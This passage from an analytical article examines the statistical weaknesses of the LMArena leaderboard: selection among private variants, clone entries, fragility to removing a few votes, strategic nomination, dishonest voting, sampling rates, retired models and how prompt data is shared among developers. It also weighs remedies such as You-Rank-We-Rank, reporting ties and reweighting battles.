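on average. A variant can come first because it is better, because it was lucky, or through some of each. With bell curves, the expected lead divides in proportion to the two variances, t² and s²:

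real part = c · t² / √(t² + s²)

noise part = c · s² / √(t² + s²)

Meta tested N = 27 variants, for which c is about 2.0. If s is 10 points, roughly the error after 1,200 votes, and t is 15, the winner's measured lead is about 36 points, of which 25 are real and 11 are noise. The value of t is only an illustration, because nobody has published it for Meta's variants or anyone else's.

| Case | Variants (N) | True spread (t) | Error (s) | Real part | Noise part |
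|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical variants, 3,000 votes each | 50 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 | 14 |
| Singh and colleagues' appendix | 50 | 20 | 6.3 | 43 | 4 |
| Simulation with a gain of 100 points | 10 | 65 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Illustration with 27 variants | 27 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 11 |
| Same, with only three variants | 3 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 5 |

The simulated gain of 100 points contains no noise, because the simulation drew true scores without simulating any votes. If a developer really had ten variants that far apart, choosing the best would give users a model that Arena's voters liked much more, and it would be odd to call that model's score inflated. Arena is right that Singh and colleagues called two different effects selection bias, and that in most of their examples the larger effect is a true difference between models.

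This doesn't make the ranking fair to developers that tested fewer variants. In the simulation from the slides, developer A has a weaker set of models than developer B but tests several in private, while B enters only one. A's best model can rank above B's entry. With the illustrative figures above, even if B's models were 20 points stronger on average, A would still be expected to lead, by 16 points at first and by about five after unlimited fresh votes.

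Whether the ranking misleads people depends on what they want to learn from it. Someone choosing between the two released models would correctly learn that Arena's voters prefer A's. An investor who wants to know which developer builds better models would draw the wrong conclusion. The example exaggerates B's disadvantage by assuming that B picks its entry at random. A real developer would use its own tests and would lack only the information that Arena's voters could have added.

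The advantage grows slowly with the number of tests. With the same t and s, a developer gains about 15 points by testing three variants instead of one, and about 21 more by testing 27 instead of three. If two equally good developers test 10 and 27 variants, the one that tested more can expect to lead by only about eight points. The largest gap is therefore between developers that select variants on Arena and those that don't, so it matters whether small laboratories knew they could.

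### What the chosen variant is better at

The real part of the gain is that Arena's visitors prefer the model's answers more often. In a statement reported by The Decoder, Arena's team called it "a positive thing" if early testing helps developers fit their models to what millions of users like. This is a good argument for a general chatbot, since pleasing its users is a large part of its job. But the improvement is modest. With a real lead of 25 points, voters would choose the winner over an average variant about 54% of the time.

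The effect of the choice on other uses is harder to determine because it depends on how closely Arena strength tracks skill at them. Suppose that among one developer's variants, Arena strength has a correlation of r with skill at reviewing contracts. In the example with 27 variants, the winner is truly 25 points above average when the standard deviation is 15, or about 1.7 standard deviations. Its expected skill at reviewing contracts is therefore r × 1.7 standard deviations above average, which is about half a standard deviation if r is 0.3. If r is zero, selection on Arena has no effect on expected skill at reviewing contracts, and if r is negative, it lowers that skill.

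No one has published this correlation for a set of unreleased variants. It may well be low, because variants of the same model share most of their training and a developer will already have dropped the ones that are worse at everything. The remaining candidates tend to be good at different things, as Cohere's two were. Meta acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for Arena, which also raises the question of which version should count.

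The Logic, a Canadian business publication, noted that Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst had previously said Arena doesn't show whether a model suits business customers. Frosst had an obvious interest in saying so, because Cohere sells to those customers. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla engineer with less of an interest in the matter, became "a bit suspicious" of the ranking after a Gemini model came first by a wide margin but did poorly in his own use. One user's experience can't show how common the problem is, but it is what one would expect if voters' preferences were only loosely related to usefulness for demanding work.

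Best-of-N selection can mislead readers even when the score is accurate. When a developer uses Arena to choose among variants, a high Arena score becomes weaker evidence that the model is good at anything else, because the chosen variant's appeal may be partly specific to Arena's voters.

### How quickly fresh votes remove the luck

Fresh votes are those cast after the developer has made its choice, so the choice can't have biased them. Arena's defence relies heavily on them. Its team is correct that with enough fresh votes, the part of the published score that comes from noise disappears, but how quickly depends on what happens to the votes cast before the choice.

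If Arena discarded all the votes cast before the choice, the noise part would disappear at once. The new score would still have an ordinary margin of error, but it would be as likely to be too low as too high. If Arena instead pools old and new votes, the old luck remains in the average and only becomes diluted. With n votes from before the choice and m fresh ones, the share of the noise part that remains is approximately

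n / (n + m)

In the example with 27 variants, each variant had about 1,200 votes, and luck added 11 points to the winner's score. Pooling the winner's original votes with 2,000 new ones would leave about four of those points. Reducing this to one point would take about 12,000 new votes.

Arena doesn't say in its current policy whether votes from before a model's release stay in the model's score. It argues that the bias is "asymptotically zero", meaning that the bias approaches zero as votes accumulate, which suggests that Arena combines them with later votes.

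An error of four points is small compared with most differences that matter to a user, but it is as large as the gap between first and second place in Arena's ranking in mid-November 2026. The error is largest on launch day, when journalists write about the score and the developer puts it in an announcement.

Arena also says noise inflates the best variant's score only a tiny amount, because each variant has at least 3,000 votes and no developer tests more than about 50 variants. Its current minimum is 1,000 votes, although it says it usually collects more. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 50 identical variants would score about 25 points too high on average.

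### Why silence about other tests goes unpunished

Readers might protect themselves by distrusting developers that publish only one score. A well-known argument in economics, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out in 1981, implies that this distrust could force developers to disclose everything.

Suppose five developers each have a different test result, from one to five. Everyone knows that all five have results, and nobody can lie about them. If all five stay silent, buyers will assume that each has an average result of three. The developers with a four and a five will do better by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent ones have a one, a two or a three, and assume a two. This gives the developer with a three a reason to publish, and after that the developer with a two. Only the worst result remains hidden, and buyers can work out what it is. Economists call this unravelling.

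Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that there is a result to hide. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that it can stop early when buyers don't know this, because a silent seller might have no information. Best-of-N selection on Arena is a strong example. A developer that tested 27 variants and withheld 26 scores publishes one score, just like a developer that tested only one, so readers see no sign that anything is missing.

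Readers could still assume that every developer tested many variants, and take a few points off every score. This would be unfair to a developer that tested only one, whose score needs no correction. It would also give that developer a reason to test more, since readers would lower its score anyway. If readers make no correction, a developer can get a higher score by testing more variants without losing credibility.

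Readers can't check a developer's claim that it tested only one variant, but Arena can because it runs the tests. If Arena published the number of private variants behind each released model, or certified it at a developer's request, developers with low numbers would have a reason to show them. Readers could then treat a missing number as a bad sign, so unravelling might work.

### Publishing every score, limiting tests or waiting for new votes

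Singh and colleagues asked Arena to make every score permanent and public, including those of private variants. They also proposed a published limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time per developer, and asked developers to disclose how many variants they had tested before a launch. They wanted the limit to apply to a whole company, since outsiders can't check whether two variants belong to the same product.

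Arena adopted none of these three proposals. Its policy as of October 2026 allows developers to test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena doesn't commit to disclosing how many a developer tested.

Arena instead introduced a label for scores that include votes from before the release. In the 2025 LMArena reply, the team promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would have avoided the label. With t = 15 and s = 10, luck would have added about three-quarters as many points to the score of its top model as to the score of the top model among 27.

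Under its current, broader rule, Arena marks a score as preliminary whenever it collected the votes before the model's release, however many variants the developer tested. The rule is also vaguer, because the label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes and the policy gives no number. Readers can't tell from the label whether the developer chose the model from two variants or from fifty. Journalists can also easily drop the word "preliminary" when they repeat the score, as the coverage of Gemini 3 Pro showed.

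Each of the researchers' proposals has a drawback. Publishing every private variant's score as soon as testing ended would reveal something about unreleased products, and some developers would probably stop testing on Arena. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing. In the example above, a limit of three variants would cut the expected noise from 11 points to five, but also the real gain from 25 points to 11. Developers would learn less about what users like and might release a model that users liked less.

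Arena could avoid much of the first drawback by publishing the scores of a model's tested variants, without their code names, after the model is released. Readers could use these to correct the winner's score. Suppose the variants average 1,200, their measured scores have a standard deviation of 18, and each score has a standard error of 10. The variance of the true scores is then about 18² − 10² = 224, or 69% of the variance of the measured scores. If the winner scored 1,236, the best estimate of its true score is 1,200 + 0.69 × 36, or about 1,225. Readers could not calculate this from the number of variants alone, because they would also need to know how widely the scores varied.

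Arena could also calculate a released model's public score from fresh votes alone. This would remove the noise part completely without limiting private tests or revealing their results, and developers could still use Arena to find the variant users like best. The real part would remain, and so would the question of how much Arena's voters can tell a buyer about other kinds of work. But Arena would have no score to publish on launch day, when its customers most want one.

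## Multiple entries and rankings decided by noise

Scoring every model on fresh votes alone would stop developers from benefiting from luck in Arena's private tests, but they could still benefit from luck on the public leaderboard. A developer can enter several copies of one model, leave them all on the leaderboard and advertise whichever ranks highest. The developer hides nothing, and Arena counts every vote correctly. Hays and colleagues call these copies clones, but they needn't be identical. Two versions saved at different points in the same training run may be similar enough.

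### An extra ticket in the lottery

Hays and colleagues made assumptions that favour Arena. They assume that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so unlimited votes would produce the correct ranking, and that every pair of models gets the same number of votes. They also assume that developers want to rank first, either overall or on a narrower list, such as models that anyone can download or models below a certain price.

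Under these assumptions, a clone gives the developer another chance at first place, because it collects its own votes and its score has its own random error. The other models' battles against the clone also slightly shift all their scores, including the original's. The extra chance always helps the developer, but the shift in scores can help or hurt.

The extra chance is easiest to calculate when all models are equally good. If ten developers enter one model each, luck alone decides the winner and each has a 1 in 10 chance. If n developers compete and one of them enters k copies, that developer's chance becomes

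k / (k + n − 1)

If one of ten developers enters five copies of its model, its chance of ranking first is 5/14, or about 36%, and each rival's chance falls from 10% to about 7%. The rivals can get back to 10% by entering five copies too, but then fifty models share the votes. If the total stays the same, each model gets a fifth as many votes, and its margin of error more than doubles.

Hays and colleagues also prove a general result for models of different quality. If the platform has enough models and enough votes for each pair, a developer gains on average by adding another copy of a model under two conditions. The model must have at least some minimum chance of coming first on lists that matter to the developer, and there must be at least some minimum chance that none of the developer's models comes first on those lists. These conditions exclude cases where a copy would be pointless because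 the model has no hope of coming first or the developer is already certain to win.

The result requires many votes because the proof works only if the shift in other models' scores is smaller than the gain from the extra chance, and that shift shrinks as votes and models accumulate. But more votes also leave less room for luck. If one model is clearly the best, enough votes will reveal it, and the condition that the winner be uncertain will fail. The theorem doesn't specify how many votes or models are enough, so it can't show by itself that cloning would work on Arena.

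### How far one clone would move a model

To estimate the effect on Arena, Hays and colleagues treated its published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They simulated votes, using each ranking's average number of votes per pair, and added one to five clones of each model in turn. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. Each additional clone raised them further, but by a little less than the one before.

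The gains were largest in the rankings for coding, expert-level prompts and conversations with several turns, where some models rose about eight places on average. Each of these rankings had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. The gains were much smaller on the main text ranking, which had more votes per pair. Models gained most when several others had almost the same score, because a few points gained by chance could move them above all of those models.

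The very best models gained almost nothing from cloning, because a model that never falls below third place can rise by two places at most, and scores at the top are further apart. Cloning is therefore unlikely to decide who leads the main ranking, but it could decide narrower titles, such as the best model under the permissive MIT licence. In mid-November 2026, the top two MIT-licensed models on Arena were 28th, with 1,482 ± 5 points, and 31st, with 1,480 ± 9. With slightly different luck, the lower-ranked model could have held the title.

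The simulations don't show that any developer has entered clones to gain rank. Arena does list some models more than once, because the separate entries are useful to buyers. On 22 November, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked 7th with a high reasoning setting and 13th without it, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 10th and 14th. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which store the model's numbers at different precision, ranked 252nd and 255th. Arena added two settings of Claude Opus 5 to the text ranking on the same day in July, according to its changelog.

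Listing a model's settings as separate entries can help a buyer decide whether the more expensive one is worth paying for, but it also gives the developer extra chances at a high rank. In the mid-November table, Anthropic had nine of the top twenty entries, and Google and Meta had five each. Most of these were different models, though, and strong developers would have many high entries anyway.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

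Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which makes clones nearly useless without requiring the platform to detect them. Each developer ranks its own models in advance. The platform collects votes and calculates scores as usual, then gives each model the lowest score among itself and all the models its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1,500, and ranks copy A above copy B. By chance, one copy scores 1,510 and the other 1,490. The developer can't know in advance which will score higher, so A and B are equally likely to come out ahead.

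| Measured scores | Developer's best score now | Best score if the platform averages conflicting scores | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1,510, B 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,510 | 1,510 |
| A 1,490, B 1,510 | 1,510 | 1,500 | 1,490 |
| Average | 1,510 | 1,505 | 1,500 |

Under the current rule, the developer gets the lucky score both times. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the developer's best score is always copy A's, so adding copy B doesn't help. The rule in the averaging column resembles an earlier peer-review scheme, tested at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which authors ranked their own papers. Averaging would still give the developer half the gain from cloning.

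The proof that clones don't help holds for any ranking a developer submits, true or false. The result is approximate because a clone is also a new competitor, which shifts other models' scores. With enough models and votes, a developer can gain at most a tiny amount by departing from entering each distinct model once. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning fell to about zero, although a few models still rose by up to about two places.

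Hays and colleagues also prove that if developers rank their models correctly, the largest error in any model's score can't increase. When the ranking is correct, no model ranked above a given model has a lower true score. If every measured score is within 12 points of the true one, the lowest measured score among a model and those above it is therefore within 12 points of that model's true score. In the simulations, the overall ranking also became more accurate, and this held until developers made so many mistakes that correcting their rankings would take about as many swaps as there were models.

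The rule disadvantages developers with many similar models. If five models are equally good and each score has a standard error of ten points, the lowest score will be about 12 points too low on average. This discourages developers from submitting many similar models, but it would also mislead a buyer interested in the lowest-scoring one.

### When a developer would misreport

A developer may have a reason to submit a false ranking if it cares more about one list than another. Suppose it has a closed model with a true score of 1,450 and an open one at 1,448. Neither can lead the overall ranking, but the open model could lead the list of open models. If the developer honestly ranks the closed model first, and that model scores only 1,435 by chance, the open model's score can't exceed 1,435. The developer can avoid this cap by ranking the open model first.

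Hays and colleagues prove that the gain from such a lie becomes negligible with enough votes, but the rule is needed most when votes are few. In one of their two variants, the platform applies the developer's ranking only to models whose confidence intervals overlap. A false ranking then has no effect once the votes clearly separate the models, but the guarantee against clones is slightly weaker.

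In the other variant, the platform applies the rule separately within each list. The closed model would no longer affect the open list, and a developer that enters each model once would have no reason to lie, no matter how few votes there are. But the platform would have to define every list itself, and two models could appear in opposite orders on different lists, which readers might find hard to understand.

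The proofs for both variants assume that all models enter together, but on Arena they arrive continuously. Under either variant, a developer could enter a clone, see its score, then enter another ranked above the first, and repeat this until one got a lucky score. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A platform could require developers to rank new models below their existing ones, but a real improvement would then be stuck with its predecessor's score. Combining that requirement with the confidence-interval variant would let clearly better models score higher than their predecessors, but not slightly better ones.

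Arena's changelog for late April to October 2026 includes several changes of method, but no rule like You-Rank-We-Rank.

### When two votes decide first place

Even without clones, luck can determine the order of models with nearly equal scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. In an older set of Arena data, removing two of the 57,477 votes replaced one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with another in first place.

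The two votes were upsets. In each, the version in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. The Bradley–Terry calculation gives such results extra influence because they are so surprising. Removing one loss raises a model's score by approximately

174 × p / (n × v)

points, where p is the model's predicted chance of winning that battle, n is its number of battles, and v is the average of p(1 − p) over all of them. For a model with 5,000 battles, a p of 0.95 and a v of 0.2, the formula gives about 0.17 points. Removing two such losses adds a third of a point, while the model's margin of error is about ±11.

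The two versions of GPT-4 must therefore have been almost exactly tied. The result is good evidence that the ranking couldn't separate them, but it doesn't show that two votes could make a mediocre model look excellent. The commonly quoted figure of 0.003% of votes makes the ranking sound more fragile than it is, because most of the 57,477 votes didn't involve either version. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led by four points with 4,273 votes. Removing about 50 of its wins would have erased that lead. Those wins were more than 1% of Carbon's votes, but a negligible share of the millions of votes on the platform.

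*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, by Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), extends the method to adding or reversing votes. The table compares how many votes are needed to change first place in six datasets. Arena's vision and web-development rankings are smaller than its chat ranking, and MT-bench is a set of 80 questions on which experts compared six models.

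| Data | Total votes or games | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena chat | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chat, judged by AI | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Arena vision | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Arena web development | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, judged by experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

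The two teams' counts differ because both used approximations to choose the votes. Each count is an upper bound on the number of changes needed, so a better search might find a smaller one. The 179 votes for web development are almost certainly far above the minimum, since Huang and colleagues needed only 18.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. That may be partly true, but its six models may also have been further apart, and both teams' methods make close contests look fragile whoever the judges are. Basketball was among the most fragile cases, even though the results of NBA games don't depend on subjective judgments of quality.

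Both teams also removed or changed the votes that would affect the ranking most, rather than typical ones. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random in the Arena chat data, the overall order barely moved. Careless voting does matter when it is common. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

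### Ten copies of somebody else's model

A clone of a developer's own model helps by giving the developer another chance at a lucky score. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examines a different effect, in which a model rises in the rankings when someone adds copies of another model. They call this strategic nomination. In their most striking example, adding ten copies moved a model from 19th place to 4th.

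The effect depends on who plays whom. Hays and colleagues show that when every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry order matches the order of average win rates. Suppose model A wins 50% of its battles against twenty opponents and model B wins 52%. A wins 70% of its battles against a twenty-first opponent, C, and B wins 55%. B has the higher average, at about 52% to A's 51%. After ten copies of C join, A's average rises to 57% and B's to only 53%, so A overtakes B without improving.

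This couldn't happen if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, because a weaker model would never beat C more often than a stronger one does. Real models are good at different things, and Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that users' goals differ so much that there may be no single order of quality. Collecting more votes measures the distorted average more precisely but doesn't remove the distortion.

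The rise from 19th to 4th was the largest that Fleisig and colleagues found. They simulated it with about 100,000 old Arena votes on 55 models and didn't try it on the live platform. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average across models was 2.7.

Even these figures are probably too high for a real attempt. The data contain about 67 votes per pair of models on average, so some of C's apparent weakness against A is luck. For each target, Fleisig and colleagues chose the most favourable existing model as C, which favours models that the target had been lucky against. They then gave every copy the same battle results as the original. Real copies would get new votes, so part of the advantage would disappear.

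A milder form of the same effect occurs unintentionally. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, such as all versions of Claude, and compared the ranking of the other models before and after. Including a family moved some unrelated models by one to four places. Random variation explained only part of this movement.

### Dishonest votes and possible defences

Someone who wants to raise a model's rank can also vote dishonestly. Fleisig and colleagues simulated adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes to the same data. Models rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places required fewer than 2,000 votes. Honest votes can also distort a ranking if they are concentrated on prompts that suit one model. Concentrating votes this way raised models by up to 15 places, and by up to 45 when combined with added copies.

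The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data. At that rate, Arena's text ranking in November 2026 would require about 185,000 votes, or 2% of its total. A newly listed model has less protection than that, because its score depends mainly on its own few thousand battles. Huang and colleagues cite research by Min and others in which adding a few hundred votes changed top ranks in a set of 1.7 million.

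These studies measure what manipulation could do, but none shows that a developer has done it. Keeping models anonymous makes dishonest voting only somewhat harder. In a test where a quarter of the answers came from the target model, Fleisig and colleagues' guesses were right more than 80% of the time for most open models and 40% to 50% for OpenAI's closed ones.

Arena already tries to detect bots. Researchers have also proposed requiring voters to log in, limiting how fast they can vote, and looking for accounts whose votes consistently help one model. A patient group of voters could still evade such checks. To counter concentrated prompts, a platform could sort prompts into groups and weight each group equally, but it would have to decide which groups deserve this.

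The simplest defence against added copies is to limit how many similar models can enter at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a scoring formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It limited extreme cases but did not make the ranking harder to manipulate in general. At three-quarters strength, it cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight but raised the average gain from 2.7 places to 2.8. At full strength, the average gain rose to 4.4 places.

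### What reporting ties would fix

Much of the rankings' fragility comes from giving nearly equal models different ranks. When identical copies of a model received different scores, LMArena defended the difference by pointing to the scores' confidence intervals. That defense was fair, but the rank column does not account for those intervals.

Researchers disagree about whether Arena reports ties. Haghtalab and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it displays them when confidence intervals overlap, while Hays and colleagues wrote in March that it doesn't allow them. Arena's current method shows ties only in the rank spread, not in the raw rank.

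Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, a rule that treats too many models as tied. In the mid-November table, the spreads of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 4.6 both included 3rd place, so they count as tied, even though the bottom of Carbon's score interval was ten points above the top of Claude's.

Comparing the score intervals directly would have put Carbon, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder in joint first place. That would probably still have placed Muse Wonder too high, because it trailed Carbon by 15 points and the margin of error on that difference was about ±12 (√(10² + 6²)).

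Reporting ties would remove some of these problems. The two versions of GPT-4 would have shared a rank, so removing two votes wouldn't have changed the leader. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested a stricter standard, which required a lower-ranked model's whole interval to end up above its rival's. Meeting this standard took about 13 times as many changes on average. Between 22nd and 23rd place in the chat data, the number of removed votes rose from two to 19, which is still small, probably because the models had few battles.

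Shared ranks would also make clones less useful for winning outright, because one copy would need a lucky enough score to put its interval above every rival's. But developers could still use clones to reach a tie for first. Suppose the leader has 1,510 points and a rival's true score is 1,490, each with a margin of ±10. The rival will tie for first if its measured score is 1,490 or more, which happens half the time. With five copies, at least one will succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Huang and colleagues tested ranks that allowed for uncertainty and found them similarly fragile, since removing a few votes could mean a model was no longer the sole leader.

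A rule based on overlapping intervals also rewards models for having few votes. In a version of the text ranking from 21 December 2025 with only 52,096 votes, Arena listed a Baidu model first based on 179 votes, with a margin of ±47 and possible ranks from 1st to 38th. An Alibaba model 25 points behind had 139 votes and possible ranks from 1st to 49th. Ranking them joint first would be more honest than declaring Baidu the winner, but it would also let Alibaba advertise a first place for a model that had barely been tested. A platform that reports ties would need to set a maximum margin of error for joint leaders.

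Arena could publish the probability that one model is better than another, so that a few lucky votes would change a number slightly instead of reversing a rank. Based on the mid-November figures, Carbon had roughly a 76% chance of being better than Argon, if their errors were independent and nothing else was known about the two models.

Ties and probabilities would not correct the distortion caused by copies of a third model. With enough votes, Arena could be almost certain that A's score was higher than B's, even though A was ahead only because C's developer had entered it eleven times.

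## Which models are shown and who receives the data

After a developer enters a model, Arena decides how often to show it and when to retire it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that Arena also changes a model's odds of being shown as other models are added and removed. Each battle gives the developer a vote and often a copy of the visitor's prompt, so these decisions affect both the model's score and what the developer can learn.

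### How often each model appears

Singh and colleagues estimated sampling rates from the battles that their script collected in early 2025. A model's sampling rate is the percentage of a day's battles in which it appears. For each developer, they reported the highest rate that any of its models reached on any day. These peaks were 34% each for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta, 3.4% for the Allen Institute for AI and 3.3% for Reka.

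A model that Arena shows ten times as often gets a reliable score sooner, and its developer receives ten times as many prompts.

But comparing peaks exaggerates the gap. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 appearances in 100 battles on the day after it released GPT-4.5, so the true rate that day could have been from about 25% to 43%. Google's comes from one private variant on a single day. A developer with many models will also tend to have a higher peak, for the same reason that best-of-N selection raises scores. Google had about two dozen models in the scrape, while Reka had one. Anthropic's ageing Claude 3 Opus never had a rate above 1.7%.

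Some of the variation reflects how new a model was. Recent models from Microsoft and DeepSeek, both free to download, peaked at about 13%. But on 19 March, the Allen Institute's new OLMo 2 32B appeared in 5 of 151 battles, while a private variant from Meta appeared in 27.

In its reply to the critique, LMArena said it shows the best models more often, "regardless of provider", to improve the experience for users. That is plausible, since many visitors come for free access to good models. The practice also favours developers that are already ahead, because a high rank brings more battles, and the prompts from those battles can help a developer win more votes.

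In *Chatbot Arena*, Arena's founders (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different rule, which picks each pair of models in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the margin of error on its win rate. If two pairs are equally close contests, but one has had 100 battles and the other 400, the rule is about eight times as likely to pick the pair with 100. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using this rule and urged Arena to adopt it. The rule would make better use of votes, but visitors would probably see more weak models.

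### What reweighting can correct

Because voters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, showing some pairs more often can change the scores as well as the margins of error.

Suppose model A beats model B 65% of the time, C beats A 60% of the time, and B and C are even. If every pair meets equally often, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit puts C about 12 rating points ahead of A. If A and B meet nine times as often as each of the other pairs, the same fit puts A about 13 points ahead of C, even though C usually beats A. More votes won't fix this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that different ways of choosing pairs can produce different rankings even with unlimited data.

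The standard remedy is to divide each battle's weight by the probability of choosing that pair of models. In the example, a battle between A and B would count one-ninth as much as the others, and C would regain its lead. Chiang and colleagues included this step in their 2024 method. In July 2025, three months after the critique, Arena announced an "improved reweighting scheme" that weights battles inversely to how often they appear.

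Arena now says that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased". This answers the concern that a model gets a higher score simply because Arena shows it more, but not the complaint that some models have too few votes. Reweighting widens the margins of error, as Arena acknowledges, because a few votes on rare pairs can count for a lot. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics ranking had possible ranks from 1st to 29th. Reweighting also doesn't affect who receives the prompts.

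The claim that the scores are unbiased also depends on two assumptions. Chiang and colleagues' method requires every pair of models to keep some chance of being matched, but a retired model has no chance of a new battle. Sargent and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts stays the same, but the mix on Arena has changed a great deal.

### Retired models and old prompts

By April 2025, Arena had effectively stopped using most of the models on its leaderboard in battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April, though Arena's code officially listed only 47 models as retired.

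The paper calls all 205 "silently deprecated", which seems to be a mistake. Its own breakdown by licence implies that about 38 were on the official list, leaving about 167 that Arena had stopped showing without listing them. That is still more than two-thirds of all the models.

The same breakdown compares proprietary models, which developers don't release for download, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and open-source models, which also come with a permissive licence. Between 88% and 89% of the open-weight and open-source models were inactive, compared with 80% of the proprietary ones. Arena had officially listed 30% of the proprietary models as retired, but only 2.4% of the open-weight ones. One likely reason is that Arena has to retire a proprietary model when its developer switches it off, while an open model can become inactive without being switched off.

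Retirement can distort scores because a retired model keeps its results from older prompts. The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to almost 16% by December 2024. A model that was unusually good at Russian would have gained from the increase only if Arena was still showing it.

Suppose an old model, X, and a new one, Y, are never compared directly and share only one opponent, Z. While most prompts are about writing, X beats Z 60% of the time, which puts it 70 points ahead of Z. Arena then retires X, and visitors switch to coding prompts. Y beats Z 65% of the time, for a lead of 108 points, so Y ranks 37 points above X. But if X would have beaten Z 70% of the time on coding, its lead would have been 147 points, and it would be the better model for today's visitors. Collecting more votes on Y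 can't reveal this, and neither can adding more shared opponents if X is better at coding against all of them.

Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case with four models and two kinds of task. Most battles in the first half used the old task, and most in the second half used the new one. Model D beat model B 10% of the time on the old task and 80% of the time on the new one. The researchers ran the simulation once with all four models throughout and once with D retired halfway.

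The table gives average win rates calculated from their figures, counting a tie as half a win. It simplifies the simulation by using only the old task in the first half and only the new task in the second.

| Model | Average win rate if D stays | Average win rate if D retires halfway |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| B | 55.8% | 67.5% |
| C | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| D | 45.0% | 26.7% |

Retiring D changes the order from A, B, D, C to B, A, C, D. B and C keep their easy early wins against D and never face it on the task it is good at. A would have beaten D on both tasks but gets less credit for it. These averages already weight every pair equally, so Arena's reweighting would not restore the original order.

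Singh and colleagues treat the order with D still present as the true one, but this is debatable because that order averages the old task with the new. On the new task alone, the order would be A, D, B, C. Even if Arena kept every model active, buyers would see scores based partly on old prompts. If Arena gave recent battles more weight, a retired model's score would have hardly any evidence behind it.

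A second simulation tested the effect of missing matchups, using seven models of known strength and 2,000 battles. When every pair of models could meet, the Bradley–Terry fit recovered the correct order. When each model could meet only some of the others, the fit misplaced four of the seven. If two groups of models never meet, the votes can't determine how the groups compare, because adding 100 points to every model in one group would fit the votes just as well. If 25 close battles connect the groups, the estimated gap between them has a standard error of about 70 points.

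Arena is unlikely to be in that position because it still counts old battles against retired models when it scores active ones. Those battles connect newer models that were never compared directly. Changing prompts are probably the more serious problem, and an outsider can't tell from a retired model's score how much they matter.

### Who receives the prompts

A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. When another company hosts the model, as often happens with open models, the developer doesn't see those prompts. According to Singh and colleagues, such a developer had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from its models' battles.

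The researchers estimated each developer's share of prompts from the number of battles its public models appeared in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google had 19.2%. Together, the 83 open-weight models had 29.7%, and the 41 open-source models had 8.9%. These figures don't show what anyone stored or trained on. They also leave out private variants, which can bring in a lot of data. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

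In response to the paper's figure for fully open-source models, LMArena objected that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and that the correct figure for open models was 40.9%. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

People could disagree about whether the data was shared fairly. Proprietary models received 61.4% of it, but there were also more of them. The average share was about 0.52% for a proprietary model, 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for an open-source model. The differences between individual companies were much larger. Google and OpenAI together received two-fifths of the data, largely because they had many models on the platform.

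### What the data is worth

Old prompts are useful to a developer partly because prompts recur. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena limits the effect on scores by keeping only some of the votes on its most common prompts. By July 2025, this filter was removing about 10% of all votes.

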